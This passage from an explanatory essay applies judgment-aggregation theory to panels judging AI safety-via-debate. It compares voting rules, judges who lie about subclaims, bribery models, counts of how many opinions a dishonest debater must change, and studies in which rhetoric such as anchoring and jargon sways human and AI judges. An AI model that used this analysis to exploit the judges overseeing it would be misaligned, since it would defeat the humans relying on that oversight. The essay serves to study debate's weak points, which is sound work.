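- some minimally inconsistent set contains at least three subclaims;
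- some minimally inconsistent set becomes consistent when an even number of its subclaims are replaced with their denials;
- a chain of conditional entailments leads from every subclaim to every other, passing only through subclaims.

With three or more judges, a list that meets all three conditions leaves one judge to decide every subclaim. That judge also decides the root claim if the subclaims settle it, as they do for the plan. If the list fails any of the conditions, there is an alternative to having one judge decide every subclaim.

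If the panel may leave some claims undecided, it accepts a subclaim exactly when every member of a fixed group of judges accepts it. Dietrich and Mongin call this an oligarchy. The group could be one judge, a few, or the entire panel. Using the entire panel treats all judges equally but leaves the panel with no verdict whenever they disagree.

In the contract case, if the connection rule is fixed, majority voting on the two subclaims can never lead to damages that all the judges oppose, because at least one judge is always in both majorities.

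The plan's three subclaims, "it would work", "it is fair" and "it is affordable", can't all be true together with "do not approve it", though any three of these four statements can. This set meets the first two conditions, but the third fails because, as in the contract case, no chain leads from a "no" to a "yes". Dietrich and Mongin also proved a variant that needs only the first two conditions, but assumes that the panel treats all the subclaims alike and doesn't favour any of them over its denial. For the plan, this variant again implies that one judge decides everything.

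The panel that found three different faults shows why majority voting can't satisfy the variant. Requiring unanimous support for each subclaim would stop that panel from approving the plan, but "fair" would then need three votes and "unfair" only one. A designer could instead require unanimity only when it is needed to keep the panel's verdicts consistent. The panel would then have to reject a subclaim that two judges accept, although the same two votes would be enough in another debate, so the votes on that subclaim alone would no longer decide it.

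How much a unanimous verdict deserves this protection is debatable. Mongin calls agreement for incompatible reasons spurious unanimity, and argues that the conflict between the reasons weakens the verdict's authority. He still regards the premise-based rule's unresponsiveness to individual judges as a democratic weakness that seems impossible to repair. The protection also has a practical justification when approving a bad plan would do more harm than rejecting a good one, because a unanimous "no" is a useful warning even if the judges can't agree on what is wrong.

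### Would the judges line up?

Another escape is to drop universal domain and hope that the troublesome profiles don't arise. List describes a pattern of opinions that guarantees they don't, called unidimensional alignment. The judges can be lined up so that, for every claim on the ballot, all who accept it are on one side of all who reject it. The dividing point can differ between claims.

For example, five judges, A to E, might be ordered from most to least sympathetic to the plan. A and B accept all three subclaims, C thinks the plan unfair, D thinks it unfair and unaffordable, and E rejects all three. By majority, the panel finds that the plan would work (4–1), is affordable (3–2) and is unfair (3–2), and it rejects the plan (3–2). C holds the same opinions. With an odd number of judges in a line, any majority at one end includes the middle judge, so the panel always agrees with that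 judge and is just as consistent. C is not a dictator, because different opinions could put another judge in the middle. List also proved that, on aligned panels, majority voting is the only method that satisfies anonymity and systematicity and gives consistent verdicts on every claim that isn't tied.

List suggests that judges may line up if they see their disagreement as running along a single dimension, such as liberal to conservative, with a threshold on that dimension for each claim. This is an interpretation of the mathematics, not a finding about real judges. It is also more demanding than it sounds, because the root claim needs a single threshold too. Suppose the plan is a modest increase in welfare payments, and the judges stand in order from the most to the least generous:

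| | Would it work? | Is it fair? | Is it affordable? | Approve the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | no | yes | no |
| Judge B | yes | no | yes | no |
| Judge C | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge D | yes | yes | no | no |
| Judge E | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes, 5–0 | yes, 3–2 | yes, 3–2 | no, 1–4 |

A and B think the increase is unfairly small, while D and E think the country can't afford it. With the judges lined up from A to E, supporters and opponents of each subclaim fall on separate sides, but only C, in the middle, supports approving the plan. No other ordering of the five separates supporters from opponents on every subclaim and on approval. The plan passes under the premise-based rule and fails under the conclusion-based rule.

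A conjunctive root claim is safe if judges at the same end of the line are the more favourable ones on every subclaim. Disagreements over values often won't fit this pattern, since a compromise may offend judges at both ends for opposite reasons. There is also no obvious reason for a judge's forecast of whether a plan will work to match their views on fairness. A panel with one broad split for or against the plan is the most likely to fit the pattern, while a panel chosen to represent several different values is among the least likely.

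List and Pettit consider whether discussion could bring judges' opinions closer together, but cite research by Cass Sunstein that casts doubt on this. Judges would also be aligned if each sided with one debater on everything, but their votes on the subclaims would then give little information beyond which debater each judge preferred. Alignment is sufficient but not necessary for consistent majorities, so a panel without it may still have no conflict to resolve.

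### What the theorems leave open

One profile that defeats a method is enough to prove that it fails. The theorems therefore apply equally whether a panel would meet such a profile once in a thousand debates or in most of them. List's calculations for large panels showed that how often the two voting rules disagree depends heavily on how likely judges are to hold each set of opinions. Dietrich and List see their theorems mainly as a guide to which conditions a panel must relax, describing "boundaries of the logical space of possibilities".

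The theorems also take the judges' opinions as given, and they hold regardless of which debater gains from a contradiction or whether that debater is honest. But in a debate, both sides try to change those opinions, and some changes are easier to make than others. Independence also affects whether judges who care about the verdict can gain by voting against their own beliefs.

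## Judges who misreport their opinions

A judge who expects the panel to reach the wrong verdict on the root claim may be able to prevent it by lying about a subclaim. Dietrich and List (2007), in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, worked out which voting rules make this possible. The premise-based rule does, but the conclusion-based rule doesn't. This doesn't settle which rule is harder to exploit in a debate, because the theorems are about dishonest judges and the main worry there is a dishonest debater.

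### Voting against a subclaim one believes

Their example is a university committee deciding whether to give a candidate tenure, a permanent academic post. The candidate deserves tenure if and only if they are good at both teaching and research. The three judges hold these opinions:

| | Good at teaching? | Good at research? | Deserves tenure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge B | yes | no | no |
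| Judge C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes, 2–1 | yes, 2–1 | no, 1–2 |

If everyone votes honestly under the premise-based rule, the candidate passes on both counts and gets tenure. Judge C thinks this is a mistake, because she considers the candidate a poor teacher. She has already voted no on teaching, so she can't change that result. But research passes 2–1 with her vote. If she votes against her own opinion and says the research is poor, research fails 1–2 and the committee refuses tenure. Judge B could do the same by voting against teaching.

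Under the conclusion-based rule, neither judge has a reason to lie, because each casts a single vote on tenure and a false vote could only help the side the judge opposes.

With a conjunctive claim, only judges who reject it can gain from lying about the subclaims, since those who accept it already vote yes on everything. With a disjunctive claim, only judges who accept it can gain, since those who reject it already vote no on everything. In the *Tidewater* case, five justices thought the act valid. If the Court had voted on each ground separately and those five had cared only about upholding the act, they could all have voted for both grounds, and each ground would have passed 5–4.

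### Which rules are safe from lying

Dietrich and List distinguish the opportunity to lie from the motive. A rule is manipulable if, in some profile, the panel's verdict on a claim differs from a judge's sincere opinion, and that judge could change the verdict to match that opinion by submitting a false ballot while the other ballots stay the same. Whether a rule is manipulable therefore depends only on the rule, not on what the judge wants.

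They proved that a rule that accepts every profile is non-manipulable exactly when it is independent and monotonic. Monotonicity means that extra support never hurts a claim. The two conditions are enough because under independence, a judge can't change the verdict on a claim by lying about other claims, and under monotonicity, lying about the claim itself can only push the verdict further from what the judge believes.

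The conditions are also necessary. If independence fails, the panel reaches different verdicts on some claim in two profiles, even though each judge's opinion on that claim is the same in both. If the ballots in one profile are replaced with those in the other, one judge at a time, the verdict flips at some step. The judge whose ballot changes at that step has the same opinion on the claim in both ballots, and one of the two verdicts contradicts it. A judge whose honest ballot produces that verdict would therefore gain by submitting the other ballot. If monotonicity fails, a judge can sometimes defeat a claim by pretending to support it.

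The conclusion-based rule meets both conditions. The premise-based rule meets them on the subclaims, where it uses majority voting, but fails independence on the root claim.

Dietrich and List then looked for non-manipulable rules that also give complete and consistent verdicts. They required the rules to be responsive, meaning that each claim passes for some profiles and fails for others. For conjunctive and disjunctive root claims, only a dictatorship meets all these requirements. Like the dictatorship theorem that descends from List and Pettit's, this result assumes that the judges also vote on the connection rule and interpret it in classical logic.

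If the judges accept the connection rule in advance, other methods are possible. Nehring and Puppe (2007), in *Consistent Judgement Aggregation*, show that for a conjunctive claim, all of these methods require every judge in a fixed group to accept a subclaim or the root claim before the panel accepts it. If the group is the whole panel, this is the unanimity method that Mongin describes.

Even these possibilities exist only if exactly one combination of answers to the subclaims makes the root claim true, or exactly one makes it false. A conjunctive claim meets this condition because it is true only when every answer is yes, and a disjunctive claim meets it because it is false only when every answer is no. But suppose a plan merits approval if it would work and is either affordable or eligible for a grant. Three combinations make that claim true and five make it false, so by Nehring and Puppe's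 theorem the only remaining possibility is a dictatorship.

A panel can also protect itself by leaving some claims undecided, as the conclusion-based rule does with all the subclaims. Another way is to require a large majority to accept any claim or its denial. According to Dietrich and List, this guarantees that a panel of *n* judges is consistent if and only if the required number of votes is more than *n* − *n*/*z*, where *z* is the size of the largest minimally inconsistent set of claims.

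For the plan from the earlier sections, that set has four members: the three subclaims and "do not approve". By this formula, a claim needs more than 6.75 votes from a panel of nine, so at least seven. If seven judges accepted each of the four claims, there would be at most eight rejections in total. At least one of the nine judges would then have to accept all four claims, which no consistent judge can do. But the panel may not reach a decision under this rule. In the earlier example, nine judges voted 7–2 for each subclaim but 3–6 on approval, so the panel would accept all three subclaims and reach no verdict on the plan.

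Rewards in training can be fractions, so a panel might give scores instead of yes-or-no votes. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) extends the analysis to numbers. A judge can manipulate an average by exaggerating. Suppose three judges put the plan's chance of working at 30%, 50% and 80%. The average is about 53%, but the third judge can raise it to 60% by claiming to be certain. The median stays at 50% as long as that judge reports at least 50%.

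But medians can contradict one another when the quantities are connected. In their example, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output. The median output per worker multiplied by the median number of workers is 2,756 billion euros, but the median estimate of total output is 2,900 billion. They prove that, when three or more quantities constrain one another in this way, no rule that treats judges equally and is neutral between competing sets of estimates can guarantee both consistency and safety from manipulation.

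### What judges care about

An opportunity to lie matters only if a judge wants to use it. Dietrich and List point out that believing a claim is different from wanting the group to accept it. The owner of an oil company may believe that carbon dioxide emissions warm the planet but want a committee to reject this claim, because accepting it would raise the company's taxes. That owner would vote dishonestly under the conclusion-based rule too. The rule prevents misreporting only by judges who want the panel's verdict on the root claim to match their own.

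If judges want the panel to agree with them, a rule that gives them no opportunities to lie also gives them no reason to. Dietrich and List call a rule strategy-proof if it gives judges no reason to lie. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation (2026)* notes that their version is demanding because it must hold for every preference that favours verdicts closer to the judge's own opinions. For example, the rule must give no reason to lie either to a judge who cares about a single claim or to one who cares about all of them.

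Dietrich and List therefore also consider judges with narrower interests. Outcome-oriented judges care only whether the panel agrees with them on the root claim, while reason-oriented judges care only about agreement on the subclaims. The premise-based rule is strategy-proof for reason-oriented judges. If Judge C were reason-oriented, she would gain nothing by lying about the candidate's research, because the lie would replace a finding she agrees with with one she thinks is false.

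Whether judges on a real panel are reason-oriented or outcome-oriented is an empirical question. Dietrich and List suggest that judges may be reason-oriented when findings on the subclaims have consequences of their own, for example by setting precedents. Findings in an AI debate could have such consequences if they were reused in later debates, though a judge might then want to influence those debates too. If the vote only approves or rejects a plan, judges with strong views seem more likely to be outcome-oriented.

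It is less clear whether AI judges have preferences about outcomes. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, found that three judge models generally became more lenient when their instructions described the scores' consequences for the model being evaluated. They suspect the cause is a trained habit of avoiding conflict more than a deliberate strategy, so the finding is evidence that stated consequences can affect verdicts, but not that the judges lied.

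### Why the recorded reasons can become worthless

Dietrich and List prove that if all the judges are outcome-oriented, the two rules can lead to the same verdict on the root claim, whatever the judges' opinions. Under either rule, each judge has a weakly dominant strategy, a ballot that does at least as well as any other no matter how the rest of the panel votes. When all the judges use these strategies, the verdicts match.

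Under the conclusion-based rule, a judge's best strategy is to vote honestly. Under the premise-based rule, it is to decide on the root claim and then give the same answer on every subclaim. A judge who wants to reject a conjunctive claim votes no on every subclaim, because a yes on any of them could be the vote that gets it accepted. A judge who wants to accept the claim votes yes on every subclaim, which is also the honest vote.

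Consider the three judges who each found a different fault in the plan. Their votes under the premise-based rule would be:

| | Honest votes | Votes of outcome-oriented judges |
|---|---|---|
| Would it work? | yes, 2–1 | no, 0–3 |
| Is it fair? | yes, 2–1 | no, 0–3 |
| Is it affordable? | yes, 2–1 | no, 0–3 |
| Verdict on the plan | approve | reject |

All three judges want to reject the plan, so the panel would also reject it under the conclusion-based rule. But under the premise-based rule, the record shows a unanimous finding that the plan would fail, is unfair and costs too much, even though two of the three judges disagree with each of those findings. The record is no use to the proposers or an auditor, because each judge gives the same answer three times, which reveals no more about the judge's reasons than a single vote on approval would.

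This undermines a main attraction of the premise-based rule. Pettit and others favour it because voting on reasons lets a group base its decision on reasons it has accepted together. A panel of outcome-oriented judges would still announce reasons, but it would have chosen them to fit the decision.

Other combinations of ballots can also be stable. On the tenure committee, Judge C could lie about research while Judge B voted honestly. The committee would refuse tenure, as both of them wish, and nobody could gain by changing their vote. The record would show the judges' real majority on teaching and a false one on research, and readers couldn't tell from it which was which.

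The ballots also don't show which judges lied. A judge who votes no throughout may be lying, but may instead sincerely find fault with everything, or have found the opponent more convincing overall and sided with it on every point. Comparing a judge's votes with a written explanation might help, but a judge willing to cast a false vote could also write a false explanation.

### When judges don't know the other votes

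Judge C could see that her vote on research would decide the outcome. Real judges may not know this, and Terzopoulou and Endriss, in *Strategyproof judgment aggregation under partial information*, asked whether hiding the other votes would keep them honest. In their example, a candidate needs a majority on research, teaching and service to the profession:

| | Alice | Bob | Carol | Deniz | Enrique | Majority |
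|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good at research? | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes, 3–2 |
| Good at teaching? | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes, 3–2 |
| Good at service? | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes, 4–1 |
| Deserves tenure? | no | yes | yes | no | no | no, 2–3 |

If Alice knows how the others will vote, she can block tenure by voting against research. Lying about service wouldn't work, because service would still pass 3–2. If she knows nothing about the others' votes and cares only about the outcome, she can vote no on all three. That ballot might block tenure and can never help the candidate get it. Secrecy therefore doesn't deter judges who care only about the outcome.

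Hiding the other judges' votes can deter lying by judges who put the outcome first but also care about the panel's findings. Suppose Alice would lie to block tenure but otherwise wants the findings to match her opinions. If she knows all the others' votes, she still lies about research. Terzopoulou and Endriss show that hiding the others' votes on only two subclaims is enough to keep such a judge honest, even if she knows all their other votes.

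If the votes on research and teaching are hidden, Alice can't rule out that everyone else will vote against teaching. Tenure would then fail without her help, and a lie about research might only add a false finding to the record. The result assumes that judges are very cautious, lying only when they might gain and can't lose. A judge willing to take a chance could still lie if a close vote seemed likely.

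Terzopoulou and Endriss also consider judges who care equally about every claim, including the root claim. These judges never gain by lying under the premise-based rule, even with full information. A judge can win the verdict on tenure by lying only if she reverses at least one finding she agrees with, so she loses at least as much as she gains. Terzopoulou and Endriss assume that judges with nothing to gain tell the truth. But if a judge cares even slightly more about tenure than about research, lying about research is worth it.

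Designers can easily collect AI judges' ballots separately and keep them hidden until everyone has voted. Letting the judges talk first, which UK AISI suggested studying, might improve their opinions but would also show them where a lie could work. The difficulty of working out how to manipulate the vote offers little extra protection, because an outcome-oriented judge facing a conjunctive claim can simply vote no on everything. Terzopoulou and Endriss cite a proof that deciding whether someone can manipulate the premise-based rule is NP-complete, but this means only that no known method is fast in every case.

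### A debater doesn't need a judge to lie

Suppose the opponent persuades Judge C that the candidate's research is poor. She casts the same ballot as when she lied, and the committee again refuses tenure. This time she is sincere, so none of the theorems counts her ballot as manipulation, even if the opponent misled her.

*Complexity Results for Manipulation, Bribery and Control of the Kemeny Procedure (2016)* uses the standard definition of manipulation, which is reporting a judgment that differs from one's beliefs. As its title suggests, researchers treat bribery and control as separate problems. Bribery, in which an outsider gets judges to change their ballots, is closer to what a debater does, though a debater offers arguments instead of money.

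Although the conclusion-based rule is safe from lying, it therefore doesn't protect the panel from persuasion. If the proponent convinces Judge B that the candidate's research is good, B sincerely supports tenure and the root claim passes 2–1. Any rule that uses judges' opinions will also use opinions that a debater has changed. Monotonicity helps to protect a panel from dishonest judges, but it also guarantees that winning a judge's support for a claim never makes the panel reject it.

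This kind of influence can affect AI judges. *Grounded but Not Immune (2026)* reports that a note asserting that a fault was present swayed AI judges far more than a note asking them to check for one. A judge misled this way can honestly report a wrong opinion.

Dietrich and List left to later research how people might argue strategically about connected claims before they vote. But their result implies that once a debater convinces an outcome-oriented judge that the plan has a single fault, the judge votes no on all three subclaims. If every judge votes this way, instead of voting on each subclaim as they see it, the two rules always give the same verdict, and neither is harder for a debater to exploit.

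## How many opinions a debater must change under each rule

If judges vote on each subclaim as they see it, which rule is easier to exploit depends on which debater is dishonest. One way to compare the rules is to count how many opinions a debater must change to reverse the verdict, where one change is one judge changing their mind about one subclaim. The rule that requires fewer changes is easier to exploit. The counts are calculated for invented panels and are not experimental results.

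### Why each rule favours a different debater

Suppose an odd number of judges vote on a conjunctive claim, such as "this plan should be approved", and each judge is consistent and accepts the connection rule. By the earlier proof, any such panel that accepts the claim under the conclusion-based rule also accepts it under the premise-based rule. The proponent therefore never has to change more opinions under the premise-based rule, and sometimes has to change fewer.

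Any changes that defeat the claim under the premise-based rule therefore also defeat it under the conclusion-based rule, where the opponent may need fewer.

The conclusion-based rule is thus at least as hard for a dishonest proponent to exploit as the premise-based rule, and the reverse is true for a dishonest opponent. For a disjunctive claim, such as "this plan needs more work", the premise-based rule is at least as hard for the proponent to exploit, and the conclusion-based rule is at least as hard for the opponent.

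All of this still holds when some opinions are harder to change than others. For example, persuading an accountant that the plan is affordable may take far more effort than persuading a colleague that it is fair. Any set of changes that wins approval under the conclusion-based rule also wins it under the premise-based rule, so the least effort needed to win is never greater under the premise-based rule.

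The argument also applies to honest debaters, because a rule that makes it harder to get a bad plan approved also makes it harder to get a good one approved.

### Two panels of five judges

The difference can be large even on a small panel. Here, five judges all oppose the plan, for various reasons:

| | Would it work? | Is it fair? | Is it affordable? | Approve the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | yes | no | no |
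| Judge B | yes | no | yes | no |
| Judge C | no | yes | yes | no |
| Judge D | yes | no | no | no |
| Judge E | no | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes, 3–2 | yes, 3–2 | no, 2–3 | no, 0–5 |

Under the premise-based rule, the proponent has to change one opinion, by convincing A, D or E that the plan is affordable. If the proponent convinces D or E, the panel approves a plan that all five judges oppose, because D still thinks it is unfair and E still thinks it wouldn't work.

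Under the conclusion-based rule, the proponent must change three opinions. Three judges have to drop all their objections, and A, B and C have only one each. The proponent must convince A that the plan is affordable, B that it is fair and C that it would work.

A second panel supports the plan. Judges A, B and C accept all three subclaims, D thinks the plan unaffordable and E thinks it unfair:

| | Would it work? | Is it fair? | Is it affordable? | Approve the plan? |
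|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges A, B and C | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge D | yes | yes | no | no |
| Judge E | yes | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes, 5–0 | yes, 4–1 | yes, 4–1 | yes, 3–2 |

Under the conclusion-based rule, the opponent has to change only one opinion. The plan loses its majority if A, B or C starts to doubt any of the three subclaims, so any of nine changes would be enough. Under the premise-based rule, the opponent has to change two judges' opinions on the same subclaim. Fairness and affordability each have four supporters, and one of them has to drop to two supporters for the plan to fail.

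The same method works for any odd panel and any conjunctive claim:

| Fewest changes needed | Premise-based rule | Conclusion-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| To win the claim | Add up the votes that each subclaim lacks for a majority | Add up the objections of the judges with the fewest, taking just enough judges to make a majority |
| To defeat the claim | Take the subclaim with the least support and count the supporters it must lose | Count the supporters that the root claim must lose |

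Even when both rules require the same number of changed opinions, those changes can be easier to get under one rule. If all five judges accept all three subclaims, the opponent must change three opinions under either rule. Under the premise-based rule, three judges must reject the same subclaim, which can happen in 30 ways. Under the conclusion-based rule, three judges must each reject any one subclaim, which can happen in 270 ways. An opponent who raises doubts about several subclaims and lets each judge pick one therefore has a much better chance under the conclusion-based rule.

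### What a briber would have to pay

Research on bribery addresses almost the same question. *Bribery and Control in Judgment Aggregation*, by Baumeister, Erdélyi and colleagues, describes an outsider with a fixed budget who wants the panel to reach particular verdicts. In ordinary bribery, each payment lets the outsider rewrite one judge's whole ballot. In microbribery, each payment buys one opinion change, meaning that one judge changes their answer on one premise and, if necessary, their view of the conclusion to match.

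The researchers asked how hard it is to tell whether a briber's budget is large enough. No reasonable rule is completely safe from interference, so they looked for rules that make it hard for a briber to find a successful plan. They proved that bribery and microbribery, like manipulation, are NP-complete for the premise-based rule, even with only three judges.

That gives no protection for the kind of claim discussed here. The team also proved that microbribery is easy to plan when the briber wants a particular answer on every premise. The proponent of a conjunctive claim does, since every subclaim must pass, and only has to add up the missing votes. The opponent's calculation is even simpler, because one failed subclaim is enough. Planning is difficult for more complicated agendas, in which several conclusions depend on the same premises in different ways and the briber has to work out which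 combination of answers would produce the desired result.

Planning is harder when a debater tries to win over as few judges as possible than when the debater tries to change as few opinions as possible. Counting judges fits a debater who gets the judges they win over to agree with them on everything. Baumeister and her co-authors give the example of a building contractor who wants the contracts for a town's new hospital and new bridge, and bribes some of the voters in the referendums on them. With many projects on the ballot, choosing the smallest group to bribe is a hard problem even though there is no conclusion to derive. On the two panels of five, counting judges gives the same numbers as counting opinions. The proponent has to win over one judge under the premise-based rule and three under the conclusion-based rule, and the opponent has to win over two and one respectively.

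Small panels also make exhaustive search possible. If nine judges each hold yes-or-no opinions on three subclaims, their 27 opinions can be combined in about 134 million ways, few enough for a computer to check them all. For larger problems, Conati, Niskanen and colleagues present algorithms as well as hardness results in *Complexity Results and Algorithms for Manipulation and Bribery in Judgment Aggregation*. Hardness proofs concern the worst cases, and Baumeister and colleagues acknowledge that showing typical cases are hard would be more useful.

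A debater's planning problem differs from a briber's. A briber knows the ballots and the price of each change, and looks for the cheapest plan that works. A debater can use any plan that works, but usually doesn't know the ballots or how hard each opinion would be to change. Training rewards whatever arguments win, so a model can learn to exploit a panel without calculating which opinions to change.

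The researchers also studied control, in which an outsider adds, removes or replaces judges, as American lawyers do when they challenge potential jurors. Control threatens AI debate only if a debater can influence who sits on the panel.

### What rhetoric did to human judges

Every judge in a debate reads the same transcript, so the debater can't aim an argument at Judge D alone. An argument that makes one judge doubt the plan's fairness will probably make others doubt it too. Counting opinion changes ignores this and treats judges as if the debater could persuade each one separately. A more realistic measure is how much an argument changes each judge's probability of accepting a claim.

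Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured such a change. They took four detective stories with known solutions and had language models debate which of two suspects was guilty. Each side gave an account of the facts, an argument and a rebuttal. The researchers then produced versions in which one side used one of four techniques:

- anchoring, which uses the first information people receive to colour their view of the rest;
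- verbosity, which makes an argument longer in the hope that it will look stronger;
- fallacies, such as presenting two options as if there were no others;
- jargon, which makes an argument sound more expert without adding to it.

The manipulative side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. The analysis covered 369 people, who each read one debate and chose a culprit, with a small bonus for being right. On average, the techniques moved choices 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own, so the study gives good evidence of an overall effect but doesn't show which techniques caused it.

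The size of the effect is harder to carry over to real debates. The researchers tested each manipulated debate on six language models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulative side and none moved away, which selected rhetoric that was likely to work. They also rewrote only the manipulative side's speeches, so the other debater could not point out the fallacy or the padding. Both choices probably made the effect larger than it would be against a live opponent. But the models that wrote the speeches were following instructions and did not tailor their speeches to individual readers. A model that had trained for thousands of debates against the same kind of judge might do better.

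Exposing the rhetoric might help. The 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulative side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. However, participants were asked which side was manipulative after they gave their verdict, so those who had already decided against a side may have been more willing to call it biased.

Speaking order seemed to matter even more than rhetoric. Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each story had a fixed speaking order, so the two figures come from different pairs of stories, and one pair may have been harder to solve.

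### From one reader to a panel of nine

The participants judged the whole question of who was guilty. Liu and colleagues did not ask them to vote on subclaims or combine their answers into a panel verdict. The following calculation is therefore an illustration, not a result of their study. It uses the 8.6 points as a plausible size for the effect of manipulation and shows what a shift of that size would do under each rule.

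This example has nine judges who form their opinions independently of one another, and whose opinions on the plan's three subclaims are also independent. If the plan is bad but superficially attractive, each judge might have a 50% chance of accepting each subclaim, and a dishonest proponent raises that to 58.6%. If the plan is good, each judge might have an 80% chance of accepting each subclaim, and a dishonest opponent lowers that to 71.4%. The table gives the chance that the panel approves the plan before and after the manipulation. It also covers milder cases, in which only one subclaim is doubtful or the opponent attacks only one.

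| | Premise-based rule | Conclusion-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bad plan, all three subclaims rise from 50% to 58.6% | 12.5% → 35% | 0.25% → 2% |
| Bad plan, one subclaim rises from 50% to 58.6%, the others stay at 80% | 48% → 68% | 13% → 22% |
| Good plan, all three subclaims fall from 80% to 71.4% | 94% → 77% | 53% → 20% |
| Good plan, one subclaim falls from 80% to 71.4%, the others stay at 80% | 94% → 88% | 53% → 40% |

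A dishonest proponent gains more percentage points under the premise-based rule, and a dishonest opponent does more damage under the conclusion-based rule, which matches the counting argument.

For the bad plan, the premise-based vote magnifies a small shift in judges' opinions. When each judge's chance of accepting a subclaim rises from 50% to 58.6%, the chance that the subclaim wins a majority of nine rises from 50% to 70%. All three subclaims then pass about 35% of the time. Under the conclusion-based rule, a judge must accept all three subclaims to approve the plan, and the chance of this rises only from 12.5% to 20%. The chance that a majority wrongly approves the plan increases about eightfold, but only to 2%.

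Manipulation affects the vote on the good plan more under the conclusion-based rule. Without manipulation, each judge has a 51% chance of accepting all three subclaims, so the odds of approval are close to even. The opponent lowers each judge's chance to 36%, which makes approval unlikely. Under the premise-based rule, each subclaim usually keeps its majority after a loss of 8.6 points because it starts with a large lead.

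The conclusion-based rule resists dishonest proponents largely because it tends to reject any plan. It rejects the good plan almost half the time even before the opponent has said anything misleading. A rule that rejected every plan would be completely safe from dishonest proponents, but it would be useless because it would never approve a good plan.

The figures also depend on the starting points. If judges begin with a 40% chance of accepting each of the bad plan's subclaims, the same shift raises the chance of approval from 2% to 10% under the premise-based rule and from 0.01% to 0.2% under the conclusion-based rule. The measured effect is also uncertain. With the original 50% starting point, a shift at the bottom of the confidence interval would raise the chance of approval to 19% under the premise-based rule and 0.5% under the conclusion-based rule. A shift at the top would raise it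 to 54% and 6%, respectively.

The comparison between the rules for the good plan depends most on applying the shift to subclaims. A loss of 8.6 points on each of three subclaims lowers a judge's chance of approving the plan by about 15 points, much more than the change Liu and colleagues measured in a whole verdict. If manipulation instead lowered that chance by 8.6 points directly, the panel's chance of approving the good plan under the conclusion-based rule would fall from 53% to 32%, rather than to 20%. That 21-point fall is still slightly larger than the 17-point fall under the premise-based rule. For the bad plan, the same adjustment raises the conclusion-based figure only from 2% to 2.5%, so the premise-based rule remains much easier for the proponent to exploit.

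Nobody has yet measured whether people are easier to mislead about a subclaim than about a whole claim. Separate questions might make judges harder to mislead, because judges have to look at each point in turn. Liu and colleagues suggest asking judges to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections before they decide, since similar checklists have helped in courtrooms. In their study, participants whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, although this doesn't show that directing people to such evidence would make them more accurate. But separate questions also give a debater several places to use the same trick, and jargon may work best on a technical subclaim.

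The calculation also assumes that only one debater uses rhetoric. Liu and colleagues never gave both sides a manipulative style in the same debate. If two equally capable debaters learned the same tricks, the effects might partly cancel, or the judges might become less accurate.

### Errors that judges share

The nine-judge calculation assumes that judges err independently, but a misleading argument often exploits a weakness that they share, and adding more judges with the same weakness doesn't help. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols: A call for solutions* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and argues on theoretical grounds that diverse juries might reduce the risk.

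In the extreme case, all nine judges always think alike. They vote as one judge would, so the two rules can't disagree. With the same starting points as before, manipulation under either rule raises the bad plan's approval rate from 12.5% to 20% and lowers the good plan's from 51% to 36%.

When the plan is bad, losing independence among the judges raises the success rate of manipulation under the conclusion-based rule from 2% to 20%. Under the premise-based rule, it lowers approval of the manipulated bad plan from 35% to 20%. Independent judges correct one another only while most of them are likely to be right. Once rhetoric has raised support for a false subclaim above one half, each additional independent judge makes the wrong answer more likely. A very large independent panel would accept all three false subclaims almost every time.

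Real panels fall between these extremes, and the result depends on which errors the judges share. If most judges have the same weakness on budgets, an opponent can use it to convince them that a good plan is unaffordable, and the plan fails under either rule. If one judge is weak on budgets, another on forecasts and a third on fairness, the opponent can mislead each about a different subclaim. On a panel of three, the plan then fails under the conclusion-based rule because every judge rejects it, but it passes under the premise-based rule because each subclaim still passes 2–1.

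When only one subclaim is false and the judges already accept the others, a dishonest proponent needs most of the panel to be wrong about that subclaim under either rule. When several subclaims are false, the premise-based rule allows a different majority to be wrong about each one, while the conclusion-based rule requires the same majority to be wrong about all of them. Errors scattered across the panel are therefore more useful to the proponent under the premise-based rule when more than one subclaim is false.

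Under the premise-based rule, choosing judges with different weaknesses therefore protects a conjunctive claim against a dishonest opponent, because no single doubt is likely to persuade a majority. Under the conclusion-based rule, it gives the opponent more doubts to choose from. Diversity still helps under this rule if it reduces the number of judges who fall for at least one argument, but not if it only spreads the same number of errors over more subclaims.

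Experiments so far show only that adding similar judges helps little. Carro and colleagues built panels of three and seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and instructed some copies to hold a correct belief about the topic and others a false one. After the debate, majority votes were right 53.8% of the time with three judges and 56.3% with seven, a difference that was not statistically significant. When most of the copies started with the false belief, voting preserved the error. Because the researchers assigned these beliefs and tested voting only on panels of identical models, the experiment doesn't show how often real judges share false beliefs or how well votes by different models would resist a dishonest debater.

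AI judges may become more biased when they debate one another. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined four biases in systems with several AI judges, including a preference for longer answers and a tendency to follow the crowd, and found that debate among the judges amplified them.

Voudouris and his co-authors also distinguish a judge's average accuracy from its accuracy on the claims that a debater can steer the debate towards. A panel might be right about 95% of subclaims and still be misled by a debater who reliably finds the other 5%. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern only average accuracy, because the researchers assigned the statements that the debaters argued for. The nine-judge calculation has the same limitation, because it gives every subclaim a fixed probability and doesn't let the debater search for the weakest one.

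Recursive debate involves such a search because the debaters choose which branch of the argument to follow, and the answer depends on a human judgment at the end of that branch. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes systematic human error as a weak point of debate and proposes protocol changes that would only partly reduce it.

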